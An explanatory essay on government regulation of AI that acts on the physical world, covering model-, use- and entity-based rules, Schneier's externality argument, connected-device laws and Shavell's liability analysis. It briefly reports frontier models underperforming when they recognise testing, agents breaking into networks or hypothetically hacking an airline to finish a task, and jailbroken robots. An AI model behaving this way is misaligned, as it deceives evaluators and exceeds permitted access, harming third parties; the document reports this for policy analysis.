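# Government regulation of AI that acts on the physical world, and whether rules should target models, uses or companies

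## How AI reaches the physical world, and what a government can regulate

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws and official rules on how people may build, sell and use AI. Part of it concerns AI that changes something outside a computer, such as software that steers a driverless taxi, guides a robot's arm in a warehouse, or gets into the machines that run a waterworks. People disagree about whether governments have more reason to regulate this kind of AI than software that only writes text. They disagree at least as much about whether rules should apply to the AI itself, what someone does with it, or the company that built it.

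*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls them all "AI legislation", even when they have very little in common. Colorado's best-known AI law deals with bias in automated decisions, while California's deals with catastrophes that might be caused by frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable in existence at the time. Telling such laws apart requires a few terms, most of which can be explained using the example of a car that has to brake.

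### From a camera to a brake

Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of one. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures shapes with laser light) scan the street, and one part of Waymo's AI combines their signals into a picture of the objects around the car. Another part predicts what the pedestrian and everyone else on the road will do next, and generates a path for the car to follow. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this sequence. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law before the car acts on it, and blocks it if it risks a collision. Both are Waymo's own accounts of its product.

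A trajectory is a set of numbers, so to slow the car, the driving software has to send an electronic command to an actuator, a part that turns the command into physical action. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the regulator's example of a linear actuator, which does the job of the brake pedal in a car with a driver. Some cars instead use a "brake-by-wire" design, in which a controller signals a separate unit at each wheel, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA FMVSS 135 Comment Period Extension*.

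The *model* in this chain is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, as defined by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers can do and run in the car. A law based on how much computing went into "the model" has to specify which of the two it means.

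The *AI system* is the model together with the software, tools, sensors and machinery through which people use it. In the taxi, the system includes the lidar, the validation layer and the brakes as well as the network that planned the path. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that the distinction between model and system was rarely clear. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture (the layout of the network), and treating everything else, including the interface for inputs and outputs, as part of the system.

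Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the line between a model and what is built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and faulted what they had built around the model rather than the model itself. Clearview AI, a US face-recognition company, argued to privacy regulators that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

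The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. Its definition of a system, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so a braking command and a paragraph of advice both count.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions. For example, software told to look for a way into a network is an agent if it scans the network, tries a password, fails and then changes its plan. A chatbot that answers one question is not an agent in this sense.

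The *developer* trains the model, and the *deployer* uses it in a product, service or workplace. Waymo is both. A hospital that offers its patients a chatbot built on another company's model is only a deployer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn against treating these roles as types of firm, since one firm can fill several. Google rents out computing, supplies data, trains models and runs applications. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. Its definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for private purposes.

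### Four routes to a physical effect

The taxi is a case of *direct control*, where an AI system commands the actuators of its own machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses the title's term for systems that perceive, learn and act in the physical world. It describes them as combining the bodies of earlier robots, which had little autonomy, with the autonomy of software agents. *Physical AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes older industrial robots as repeating one programmed movement inside a shielded cell and stopping if the workpiece was out of place. A robot with an onboard AI model is supposed to cope with the misplaced workpiece, so nobody has written down in advance exactly what it will do.

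AI can also get *access to computers that run physical systems*. For example, an agent that gets into a waterworks' control computer can operate the existing pumps and valves without needing a robot body.

Another route is *help given to a person who then acts*. The AI produces only words or designs, and the person does the physical work. This includes both someone who innocently follows bad advice and someone who wants instructions for a weapon.

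The last route is *the land, power and water that computing consumes*. Unlike the others, it doesn't depend on what the model outputs. A data centre draws the same electricity whether its models are used for harmless or harmful purposes. People who write about AI harms often set this route aside. Curl and Rozenshtein, for instance, leave environmental harms off their list and include only harms that come from using AI.

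A single event can involve more than one route, as when a person uses a model to act through a machine. Researchers have shown that robots built on language models are, like the models themselves, vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could use jailbreaking to make a robot deliberately run into people.

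### What a rule can demand

An *advance rule* is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs. Advance rules come in roughly four strengths.

The mildest kind of rule is *disclosure*, a duty to give information to the government or the public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires companies to report crashes of autonomous vehicles. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report safety incidents. Disclosure is also what US states most often ask of AI developers, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

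A *testing standard* sets a level of performance that a product must reach. For example, NHTSA's *FMVSS Updates Brake Pedal Requirements* proposes changing the US brake standard so that a vehicle no human will ever drive would not need a hand or foot brake control, but would still have to stop within the same distance as any other vehicle. The test covers braking from the command to the halt, so it doesn't show whether the model would have given the command in time. NHTSA is working on separate requirements for how such vehicles perform in real driving.

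A *licence* requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it. US aviation law works this way: the government approves the design of an aircraft and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies this idea to AI and considers three points at which a government could require a licence: before a developer trains a model, before it releases the weights for anyone to download, and before it lets customers' software send requests to a model that stays on its own computers.

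A *ban* offers no approval to apply for. Some US cities, for example, forbid their agencies to use face recognition at all.

In practice, regulation is less orderly than this ladder. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified (ARI, 2026). A company in that position needs something like a licence but doesn't know the requirements for getting one.

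*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, though the prospect of paying also gives a company a reason to be careful beforehand. Developers bear the cost of complying with advance rules and usually pass it on to customers. Under liability, by contrast, the injured person bears the loss until a court or a settlement shifts it. The EU has recently expanded liability through its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software and AI as products and, as CMS explains, holds their suppliers liable without proof of fault.

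Liability and advance rules can be confused. Curl and Rozenshtein list SB 53 under liability because the state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million. Under the definitions used here, that is a penalty for breaking an advance rule, because the developer owes the money for failing to report an incident or follow its own safety framework, even if the failure harms no one.

### What a rule can attach to

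Every law needs a *trigger*, the fact that brings a person, product or company under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts the design problem as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, and names thresholds as the standard way of doing it. For AI there are four main places to look for a trigger:

- **Use-based regulation** applies because of what someone uses an AI system for, such as driving a car or screening job applicants.
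- **Model-based regulation** applies because of a property of the model, such as its tested capability or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.
- **Entity-based regulation** applies because of a property of the developing company, such as its revenue or its yearly spending on research.
- **Regulation of physical inputs** applies to things that AI, or a person acting with its help, cannot do without, such as chips, data centres or made-to-order DNA.

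By early 2025, most thresholds that governments had written specifically for AI were based on training compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 order by President Biden, since rescinded, used 10^26.

A law's trigger determines whom it covers, but not what it requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) build their proposal on this distinction in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would select companies by a measure such as total research spending. The law could still require those companies to test a particular model, and could also impose duties unrelated to any one model, such as watching for sabotage by employees. Calling a law "model-based" therefore only partly describes what it requires.

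### Three hard examples

The table covers a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose, an agent that enters a water utility's network, and a warehouse robot that injures a worker. For each case, it shows how the AI reaches the physical world and gives three example rules that might apply, one each for models, uses and companies. Not all of these rules exist.

| Event and route | Use | Model | Company | Physical input |
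|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose (help to a person) | Standards for AI that gives medical advice | Tests of how often the model errs on medical questions | Duty on the developer to report serious errors | Prescription controls on the drug |
| Entry to a water utility (access to computers) | Criminal law on breaking into computers | Tests of hacking ability before release | Duty on the developer to monitor its agents | Identity checks on customers who rent computing |
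| Injured warehouse worker (direct control) | Machinery and workplace safety law | Tests of the model that guides the robot | Duty to keep safety procedures across all products | Nothing that fits well |

Responsibility for the wrong dose is hard to assign because so many people could have prevented it. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a similar case, medical misinformation from an AI system, and identify four parties who could have acted. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful with medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Tort law, the law of compensation for injury, has a principle for such cases, which puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but people can reasonably disagree about who that was here. The route from the model to the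 patient can also change easily. If the hospital had connected the same model to an infusion pump, the wrong number would have gone straight to an actuator, and the case would have become one of direct control.

In the water utility case, it is hard to find someone to hold responsible. The person who gave the agent its instructions may be abroad or anonymous, or there may be no such person if the agent strayed into the network while doing some other job. A rule on use then can't be enforced against anyone, which pushes lawmakers to regulate the developer or the supplier of computing instead. They could also require the utility to secure its network, a duty that fits none of the four columns because it falls on the target of the attack. The AI Act counts a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, so an agent that got in, looked around and left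 would probably not qualify under that heading.

Robots are harder to regulate than they look, even though factories and warehouses have had safety law for generations. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived. The causes they list for accidents of this kind range from a badly specified goal to a hardware fault, which would have little to do with AI. A single robot may involve three firms: the developer of the model, the maker of the robot and the warehouse that deploys it. In Europe a fourth, the integrator that installs the robot, may take on a manufacturer's duties if it modifies the machine substantially. CMS counts seven bodies of law that can now apply to a single robot, including product safety, AI, liability, IT security and data protection.

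An accident alone, then, does not settle whether the law should have regulated the model, the use or the company. Each choice also burdens different people who have done no harm. Supporters of rules on uses want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to leave users free to apply what developers have made. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules on uses end up burdening developers anyway, that rules on models go out of date, and that large developers are a better target for regulating the most advanced AI.

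## The argument that physical reach calls for regulation

Before deciding what a rule should attach to, a government needs a reason to have the rule at all. For computers that act on the physical world, the security technologist Bruce Schneier offered one in *Click Here to Kill Everyone* (2017). He was writing about webcams, thermostats and cars, and has since extended the argument to AI. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

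1. Networked computers now sense, decide and act. A smart thermostat reads the temperature, works out what to do and turns on the furnace.
2. When such a computer fails, or someone breaks into it, the result can cost life and property as well as data.
3. The people who suffer are often neither the buyer nor the seller of the device.
4. Markets therefore supply too little safety, because neither side of the sale has a reason to pay for more.
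5. Only public rules can correct this.

Schneier calls the whole network of such devices a "world-size robot" because it senses, thinks and acts, which is the classic definition of a robot. Nobody designed it, and different people control different parts of it. Economists call a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller an *externality*. Schneier compares such a cost to invisible pollution.

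Physical reach also changes which security failures matter most. For most of the history of computer security, the main worry was stolen data. In a car, altered data or a blocked command can make the brakes fail at speed, which is more dangerous than a stranger listening through the microphone.

### The Dyn attack

Schneier's main example is an attack on 21 October 2016 against Dyn, a New Hampshire company that ran part of the system that translates website names into the numeric addresses computers use. The attackers had hijacked many webcams and digital video recorders, mostly by trying factory-set passwords, and used them to flood Dyn with traffic. For several hours, Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other sites were unreachable or worked only intermittently.

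According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the attackers wanted to take Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline. Dyn's other customers went down too, though the attackers don't seem to have been targeting them. Sony put its loss at about $2.7 million. One of the attackers, a juvenile at the time, pleaded guilty four years later.

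This is an especially clear case of market failure. The owner of a hijacked video recorder couldn't tell that anything had happened, since it still recorded television, and didn't know the people it was harming. The manufacturer earned a thin margin, had little or no security staff and had already moved on to newer models. Many of the devices couldn't receive a fix, so the only remedy was to throw them away. Schneier (2016), in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, added that people keep a video recorder for a decade and a refrigerator for 25 years, so insecure ones will stay in use for a long time.

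The Dyn attack harmed innocent third parties, though not physically. Schneier told the House committees that it was benign in many ways because nobody died and no property was destroyed. To show that lives are at stake, he cited security holes in St. Jude Medical's implantable heart devices, cars that researchers disabled over the internet, and a thermostat that two researchers locked with ransomware. These were mostly demonstrations, and a faulty heart device endangers the patient who has it, who is much closer to being a customer than a bystander. The argument is strongest for machines that can physically harm bystanders, such as a car that could be hacked and driven into a crowd.

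The attack also involved fewer devices than Schneier's "millions". Dyn first spoke of tens of millions of internet addresses, then revised its estimate to at most 100,000 devices, according to The Register's *How many Internet of S\*\*t devices knocked out Dyn?* (2016). The Register concluded that the address system needed fixing if so few home gadgets could bring it down. One could instead take the lower number as making things worse, because it means the attack was easier.

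### Right first time, or patched later

Schneier thinks good rules for such devices are hard to write because the devices combine two kinds of engineering. People who build aircraft, medical devices and buildings try to get the design right before anyone uses it, through long testing, certification and government approval, because a mistake can kill. Software companies release early, find the faults in use and send out fixes, which works tolerably well as long as a fault wastes only a few hours of someone's time.

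A modern car is both a physical machine and a software system. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to fix one software vulnerability, while a year later Tesla sent a security patch to all of its Model S cars overnight. Tesla's method is faster, but Schneier asks what an attacker could do with a channel that can change every car in a night. Government approval can also create security risks, since some medical systems can't receive security patches without invalidating their approval. Schneier wants to combine government approval with rapid patching but admits that nobody has worked out how.

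Schneier proposes a single new US agency for networked computers, perhaps called the Department of Technology Policy. Separate agencies now regulate aircraft, cars, medical devices and communications equipment, and a phone app that logs its owner's health, adjusts the heating and connects to the car falls under at least four agencies. The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, which Schneier thought too narrow. Schneier points out that trains, cars, aircraft, radio and nuclear power all led to new agencies, and says that such an agency matters as much for gathering expertise in one place as for writing rules.

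The rules he wants include testing, patching and secure default settings, with liability for companies that neglect them. He also wants devices to keep some basic function when they lose their connection. He would leave some systems off the network if nobody can make them secure enough for what they control. In 2016, members of the House committee doubted that the government would be willing to expand this way, MeriTalk reported.

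### From webcams to AI models

In his 2018 book, Schneier was less worried about AI than about the machines it would run. He wrote that most of the risks of a driverless car already existed in an internet-connected car with a driver. In June 2023, he quoted that passage in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* and added that he did worry about the direct physical effects of AI and robotics and their exposure to *class breaks*, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every copy of a product. Later that year, in *The World as a Robot*, Schneier (2023) predicted that people would start connecting language models to sensors and actuators in 2024, and that the models would take over the "thinking" part of what he called the world-size robot.

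*Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), which Schneier wrote with Davi Ottenheimer, cites actual deaths, whereas the earlier essay cited demonstrations. In 1979 a one-ton robot at a Ford casting plant killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker who had climbed into a storage rack because the machine was running slowly. Workplace robots caused 41 recorded deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017. Schneier and Ottenheimer think this is an undercount, and they compare robots to steam boilers and early aircraft, which governments regulated only after people had died. Still, 41 deaths is fewer than two a year, and many of the robots involved had nothing that anyone would now call AI.

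In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders apply the argument to AI law. They call for safety rules on AI and robots that cover every way AI affects the physical world. They also say regulators should stop concentrating on a model's size, its capabilities or whether its code is open, and should instead constrain the choices of the companies that develop AI and the people who use it.

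By 2026 Schneier was describing the physical connection as a fact, writing in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that AI models control physical systems and are "in effect, robots that affect life and property". He was writing about Fable, a model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to forbid any foreign national from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut the model off for everyone.

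In the 2017 argument, the video recorders did harm only after someone hijacked them. The essay adds that an AI agent can do harm while carrying out an ordinary request, because nobody can list everything they don't want it to do. Schneier suggests that an agent asked to book a sold-out flight might hack the airline. He offered this as a hypothetical, shortly before that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

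He also argues that much of a model's power can come from the "harness", the ordinary code that connects it to tools and decides how to use it. He reports that a Prague company used a smaller, cheaper model with a better harness to reproduce the few of Anthropic's cybersecurity results that outsiders could check. If he's right, banning one model would delay access to its capabilities by a few months at best, and rules triggered by the model would miss the harness, which is part of what makes the system dangerous. This fits his and Sanders's preference for regulating people and companies.

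The essay gives no example of a model controlling a physical system, but another 2026 essay by Schneier and Sanders, on the US government's list of its own AI projects, does. The Department of Energy is testing AI to control nuclear reactors, including automatic responses to safety incidents. Schneier and Sanders say that automated control is already a well-studied and common part of running a nuclear plant, that any project on the list could be done responsibly, and that the government discloses too little for anyone to judge. So even for a reactor, they don't call for a halt or treat physical control as enough to condemn a use.

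### Objections to the premises

Physical hardware can slow harm down. Software can be copied in seconds, but somebody has to build a robot, ship it and keep it powered, and people nearby can fence it off or cut the electricity. These limits weaken any argument that moves straight from "AI can act physically" to "AI can do physical harm on a huge scale".

Class breaks, in which one flaw compromises every device of the same type, are the best reply to the argument that hardware slows the spread of harm. Machines are slow to build, but millions of cars, locks and thermostats are already in use. In his testimony, Schneier cited a paper showing how a flaw in smart lightbulbs could spread from bulb to bulb until an attacker controlled every one in a city. Whoever found the vulnerability used against Dyn published the code, and within a week a dozen attack tools were using it. The time needed to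 build hardware therefore gives good protection against robots that nobody has built yet, but rather little against attacks on a fleet of identical cars that all take their updates from one place.

Another objection is that dangerous products already have regulators. Industrial robots in the United States fall under a 1970 workplace safety law and under technical standards that require risk assessments and protective measures. A new agency for everything with a computer in it would cover nearly everything, and it would still need specialists in subjects as different as brakes and hearts. Schneier's example of the phone app does show a gap between agencies, but his example of the unpatchable medical systems shows a bad approval rule at an existing regulator, and the obvious remedy is to change the rule.

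The claim that only public rules can help is the weakest of the five. An externality means that the market will get something wrong, but not that a government will do better, and Schneier openly acknowledges that governments can do worse. He complains that US copyright law lets companies threaten researchers who expose security flaws, and that the FBI wants manufacturers to weaken encryption. Private remedies also existed in the Dyn case, since a website that depends on one address provider can hire a second. That leaves the cost with the victims, which seems unfair, but it might be cheaper than securing every webcam.

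Rules on physical machines also have drawbacks. In a report on robots, RAND, a US research organisation, finds few if any ways to restrict combinations of robotic capabilities across the board without risking economic competitiveness. It still recommends mandatory security levels, robots built for specialised jobs, and bans on the combinations that pose excessive risk. Schneier therefore needs to compare particular public rules with the alternatives, including lawsuits, but in his 2017 essay he mostly asserts the result of that comparison.

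### One fault in a spreadsheet, a pacemaker and a stock exchange

The remaining doubt is whether the argument should apply only to physical harm. In *The Internet of Things Will Upend Our Industry*, Schneier regards a spreadsheet crash, in which the user loses some data, as fundamentally different from a car crash, which can kill the driver, even if the same vulnerability caused both. However, purely digital harm can also be grave.

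Suppose the same faulty code, which misplaces a decimal point, runs in three systems. In an accountant's spreadsheet, it makes an invoice a tenth of the correct amount. In a pacemaker, it cuts the electrical pulse to a tenth of the strength needed to keep the heart beating, and the patient may die. In a stock exchange's computers, it prices shares at a tenth of their value, which triggers automatic selling. Brokers fail, and people who have never bought a share lose part of their pensions. The table adds the Dyn attack for comparison.

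| Machine | Direct physical effect? | Loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | No | A wrong invoice | Yes | The user and a client |
| Pacemaker | Yes | A death | No | The patient |
| Stock exchange | No | Failed firms, lost savings | Partly, by cancelling trades | Many people who never traded |
| Webcams in the Dyn attack | No | Hours of service, millions of dollars | Service yes, income no | Strangers |

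The exchange fits Schneier's premises about third parties and markets better than the pacemaker does, although nothing in it moves. Small changes to these examples matter more than whether a machine has moving parts. If the exchange cancels the trades that evening, most people are back where they started. If a hospital ward uses the spreadsheet to work out drug doses, the spreadsheet can kill someone, just as the pacemaker can.

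The externality argument barely applies to the pacemaker, since the patient wants it to work and will pay for quality. Yet hardly anyone would leave pacemakers unregulated, so there must be another reason to regulate them. Patients can't inspect the code, and a fatal failure gives them no chance to learn from it and choose a better brand. A complete case for regulation would need a premise about what buyers can know as well as the one about third parties.

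"Physical" therefore seems to stand mainly for severe, irreversible harm. It's a fairly good proxy, because physical harm is harder to test for and to reverse than digital harm. *Open questions in physical AI safety* explains that developers can test a digital action on an exact copy of its surroundings, log it and reverse it, but can only approximate each of these safeguards for a physical action. A simulator never quite matches the world, and a robot's log records the robot's interpretation of its surroundings, which may be wrong.

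Physical reach is only a proxy for severe, irreversible harm to outsiders. A law triggered by physical reach alone would cover a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair, which needs no legislation, but miss the publication of stolen medical records, which nobody can reverse. Lawmakers worried about such harm would do better to make it the law's trigger and treat physical reach as one sign of it.

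### What governments did about connected devices

Schneier also predicted that regulation was inevitable because a fatal disaster would frighten governments into acting, and that the only choice was between smart rules and stupid ones. He told a London security conference that governments were one disaster away from doing something, according to Naked Security's *InfoSec 2017* (2017). A few months earlier, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission had said the agency would wait and see.

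California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), which took effect on 1 January 2020 and requires manufacturers to give any device that can connect to the internet "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this standard if each unit has its own password or makes the user set a new login before first use. The password rule targets the weakness behind the Dyn attack. Schneier had suggested letting companies like Dyn sue the manufacturers, but the law gives victims no right to sue and leaves enforcement to public lawyers such as the state's attorney general. California has since added another way to comply, through a security label backed by third-party assessment, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

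Britain's rules for consumer smart devices came into force on 29 April 2024. The UK government's *Regulations* page lists three security requirements: no universal default or easily guessable passwords, published information on how to report a security problem, and a published minimum period for security updates. The last requirement is only to tell the customer, so a manufacturer can meet it by announcing a short period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Australia now has the same three duties for devices made from 4 March 2026. *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* (Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw, 2026) reports that awareness of them has been mixed.

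The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, requires much more. Manufacturers must design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest applies from 11 December 2027, so it's too early to look for results. The act also covers software sold without a device.

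These laws don't use physical danger to decide which products they cover. The British rules exempt medical devices, electric-car chargers and smart meters, and since February 2025 they have also exempted motor vehicles. California exempts devices whose functions are subject to federal security requirements. The products most able to hurt someone are often exempt, largely because they already have regulators. The laws therefore cover mostly webcams, televisions and baby monitors, which is about the right scope if the aim is to prevent another Dyn attack.

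Evidence that the laws work is thin. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's technology department (DSIT), is based on answers from 33 of the 394 manufacturers that researchers approached shortly before the rules took effect. Of the 33, 52% had already met the password requirement for all their products and 27% the one on update periods. Firms willing to talk to the government about compliance probably comply better than average. Most respondents found the requirements easy enough to meet and complained more about the timetable, unclear scope and differences from the EU's rules.

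There is less evidence from after the rules took effect. Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices* reports that the company SafeShark found, in its own checks, that 10% of products came with some of the required information but not the support period. The British regulator, OPSS, groups its published enforcement actions from October 2025 onwards under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected-device security, though it may be handling such cases informally. None of this evidence measures whether attackers now hijack fewer devices, which is what matters most to outsiders.

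Schneier's forecast was half right. Several governments regulated connected devices without waiting for a fatal disaster, but the single US agency never appeared. In *Technology Regulation is Outdated with Bruce Schneier*, he now says that the United States doesn't pass laws that moneyed interests oppose, while Europe at least tries. In his June 2026 essay, he writes that the United States has no appetite for regulating AI companies effectively and even-handedly.

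A forecast of bad regulation gives companies and engineers a reason to prepare for it, and perhaps to fight it, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't have justified the rules. Each rule still has to be judged by the harm it prevents and the burdens it imposes. The order against Fable, for example, was about as sudden as anything Schneier had predicted, but it came without a disaster, and he thinks it won't help.

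## When advance rules do better than lawsuits or company promises

Schneier's argument depends on harm to outsiders, but lawsuits can also make a company pay for that harm. If every injured outsider could sue and collect in full, the company would treat their losses as its own and spend on safety accordingly, without an official telling it how. Anyone who wants an advance rule therefore has to explain why lawsuits wouldn't be enough.

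The usual starting point is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability and safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that the law is mostly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents to the courts and directly limiting serious hazards to health and the environment. Powerful AI can cause both kinds of harm. A robot arm that breaks a worker's wrist is an ordinary accident, while a model that helps someone spread a disease is more like an environmental hazard.

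### Shavell's four factors, applied to AI

The best argument for liability is that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer has seen its model's training data, test results and near misses, and can choose precautions based on them. Federal officials in the United States know mostly what developers decide to tell them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its AI testing centre has the power to require reports of AI incidents.

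But developers don't understand their models as well as a boiler maker understands a boiler. Mehta cites research in which frontier models underperformed when they recognised that they were being tested, so even a developer's own results may understate what a model can do. Sometimes the government knows more than the developer, for example from intelligence about which foreign hackers are trying to steal a model.

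Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. The company can't lose more than it owns, so harm beyond that amount has no effect on its decisions. Shavell, who puts this argument into equations in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), remarks that an injurer's potential for harm is often great compared with its assets, "even if the party is a large firm".

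Lawsuits also work less well when those who cause harm may escape being sued. Shavell's examples are health and environmental damage, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source or the harm is spread across very many people. Both problems arise with AI. A utility that finds an intruder in its network may never learn which model the intruder used. US courts also usually refuse to make careless parties compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which would rule out claims by many of the businesses that lost sales during the Dyn attack. Some cases are easier to trace, and California is already suing OpenAI over break-ins by the company's agents.

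Either advance rules or lawsuits can cost less to administer. Courts act only when someone claims to have been harmed, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, weigh that expense against the safety that lawsuits add to what market forces and regulation already provide. For AI, which approach costs less probably depends on how many companies there are to supervise. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, so a small staff with rare skills could supervise them. Supervising every clinic and warehouse that uses AI would take a great many inspectors, so lawsuits look cheaper there.

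### A $20 million precaution

Suppose a developer's agent has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to hospitals and power companies. Better monitoring would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected damage by $50 million, so the monitoring would have a net benefit of $30 million.

If the developer could pay the full $10 billion and was certain to be sued, it would buy the monitoring, because it would save the $50 million itself. If it had only $2 billion to lose, a $10 billion accident would bankrupt it and leave the victims to bear the other $8 billion. The monitoring would then save the developer half a percent of $2 billion, or $10 million, which is less than the $20 million price. It would therefore decline, even if nobody at the company was reckless or dishonest.

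A low chance of losing in court has the same effect. A developer that could pay the full damages, but has only a 30% chance of having to, saves an expected $15 million and also declines.

In Shavell's notation, the best level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a successful suit and *y* is what the company owns. In this example, it buys the monitoring only if *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y* exceeds $4 billion.

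A regulator could require the monitoring, which would recover the $30 million gain. But suppose the regulator misjudges the technology and requires $80 million of testing that lowers the risk only as much as the monitoring would have. The public then gets $50 million worth of safety for $80 million, so the rule is worse than having no rule.

| Case | Cost of care | Developer's own saving | Does it take care? | Net effect on everyone |
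|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, certain to face suit | $20m | $50m | Yes | $30m gain |
| Has only $2bn to lose | $20m | $10m | No | None |
| Can pay in full, 30% chance of having to | $20m | $15m | No | None |
| $2bn to lose, rule requires monitoring | $20m | $10m | Yes, by law | $30m gain |
| $2bn to lose, rule requires costlier tests | $80m | $10m | Yes, by law | $30m loss |

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. If another developer's worst accident would cost $1 billion, requiring the same monitoring would prevent $5 million of expected harm, $15 million less than the monitoring costs. The most dangerous companies can meet the standard and still take less care than they should.

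Shavell usually favors combining regulation and liability, so that companies must meet a standard and are still liable for any harm they cause. The most dangerous companies then have a reason to exceed the standard, so the regulator can set it lower and put less of a burden on safer ones. But liability alone is best if companies can always pay for the harm and never escape suit, and it adds nothing to regulation if they have very little to lose. Shavell also assumes that every company obeys the standard, which makes regulation look better than it would if some were willing to cheat.

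### Companies that could afford the damages

For an accident that costs $10 billion, like the one above, inability to pay is a poor reason to regulate the leading AI developers. The largest of them are far bigger than any company was in 1983, when Shavell made his remark about large firms. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could pay for the accident with little more than five weeks' profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, and OpenAI still loses money, but investors value each of them far above the $4 billion at which the monitoring becomes worth its cost.

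Advance rules can do better than lawsuits even for large companies when the harm runs into trillions of dollars, as it did in the Covid-19 pandemic, because even a large company may be unable to pay for all of it. Suppose a $20 million safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, but a developer with $1 trillion to lose reduces its own expected loss by only $10 million, so it declines to buy the safeguard.

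Market value also overstates what victims could collect. Much of OpenAI's value comes from expected future profits, which might vanish if the company caused a disaster. A company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little. Many businesses that adapt or deploy models are small. A start-up that connects a downloaded model to a fleet of delivery robots may own little besides the robots.

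### Making liability work for catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the remedy is better liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use lawsuits mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the basic problem, that developers impose risks on other people. It also doesn't require officials to know which precautions work, because a developer that invents a better safeguard has a reason to use it at once, even if nobody in government has heard of it.

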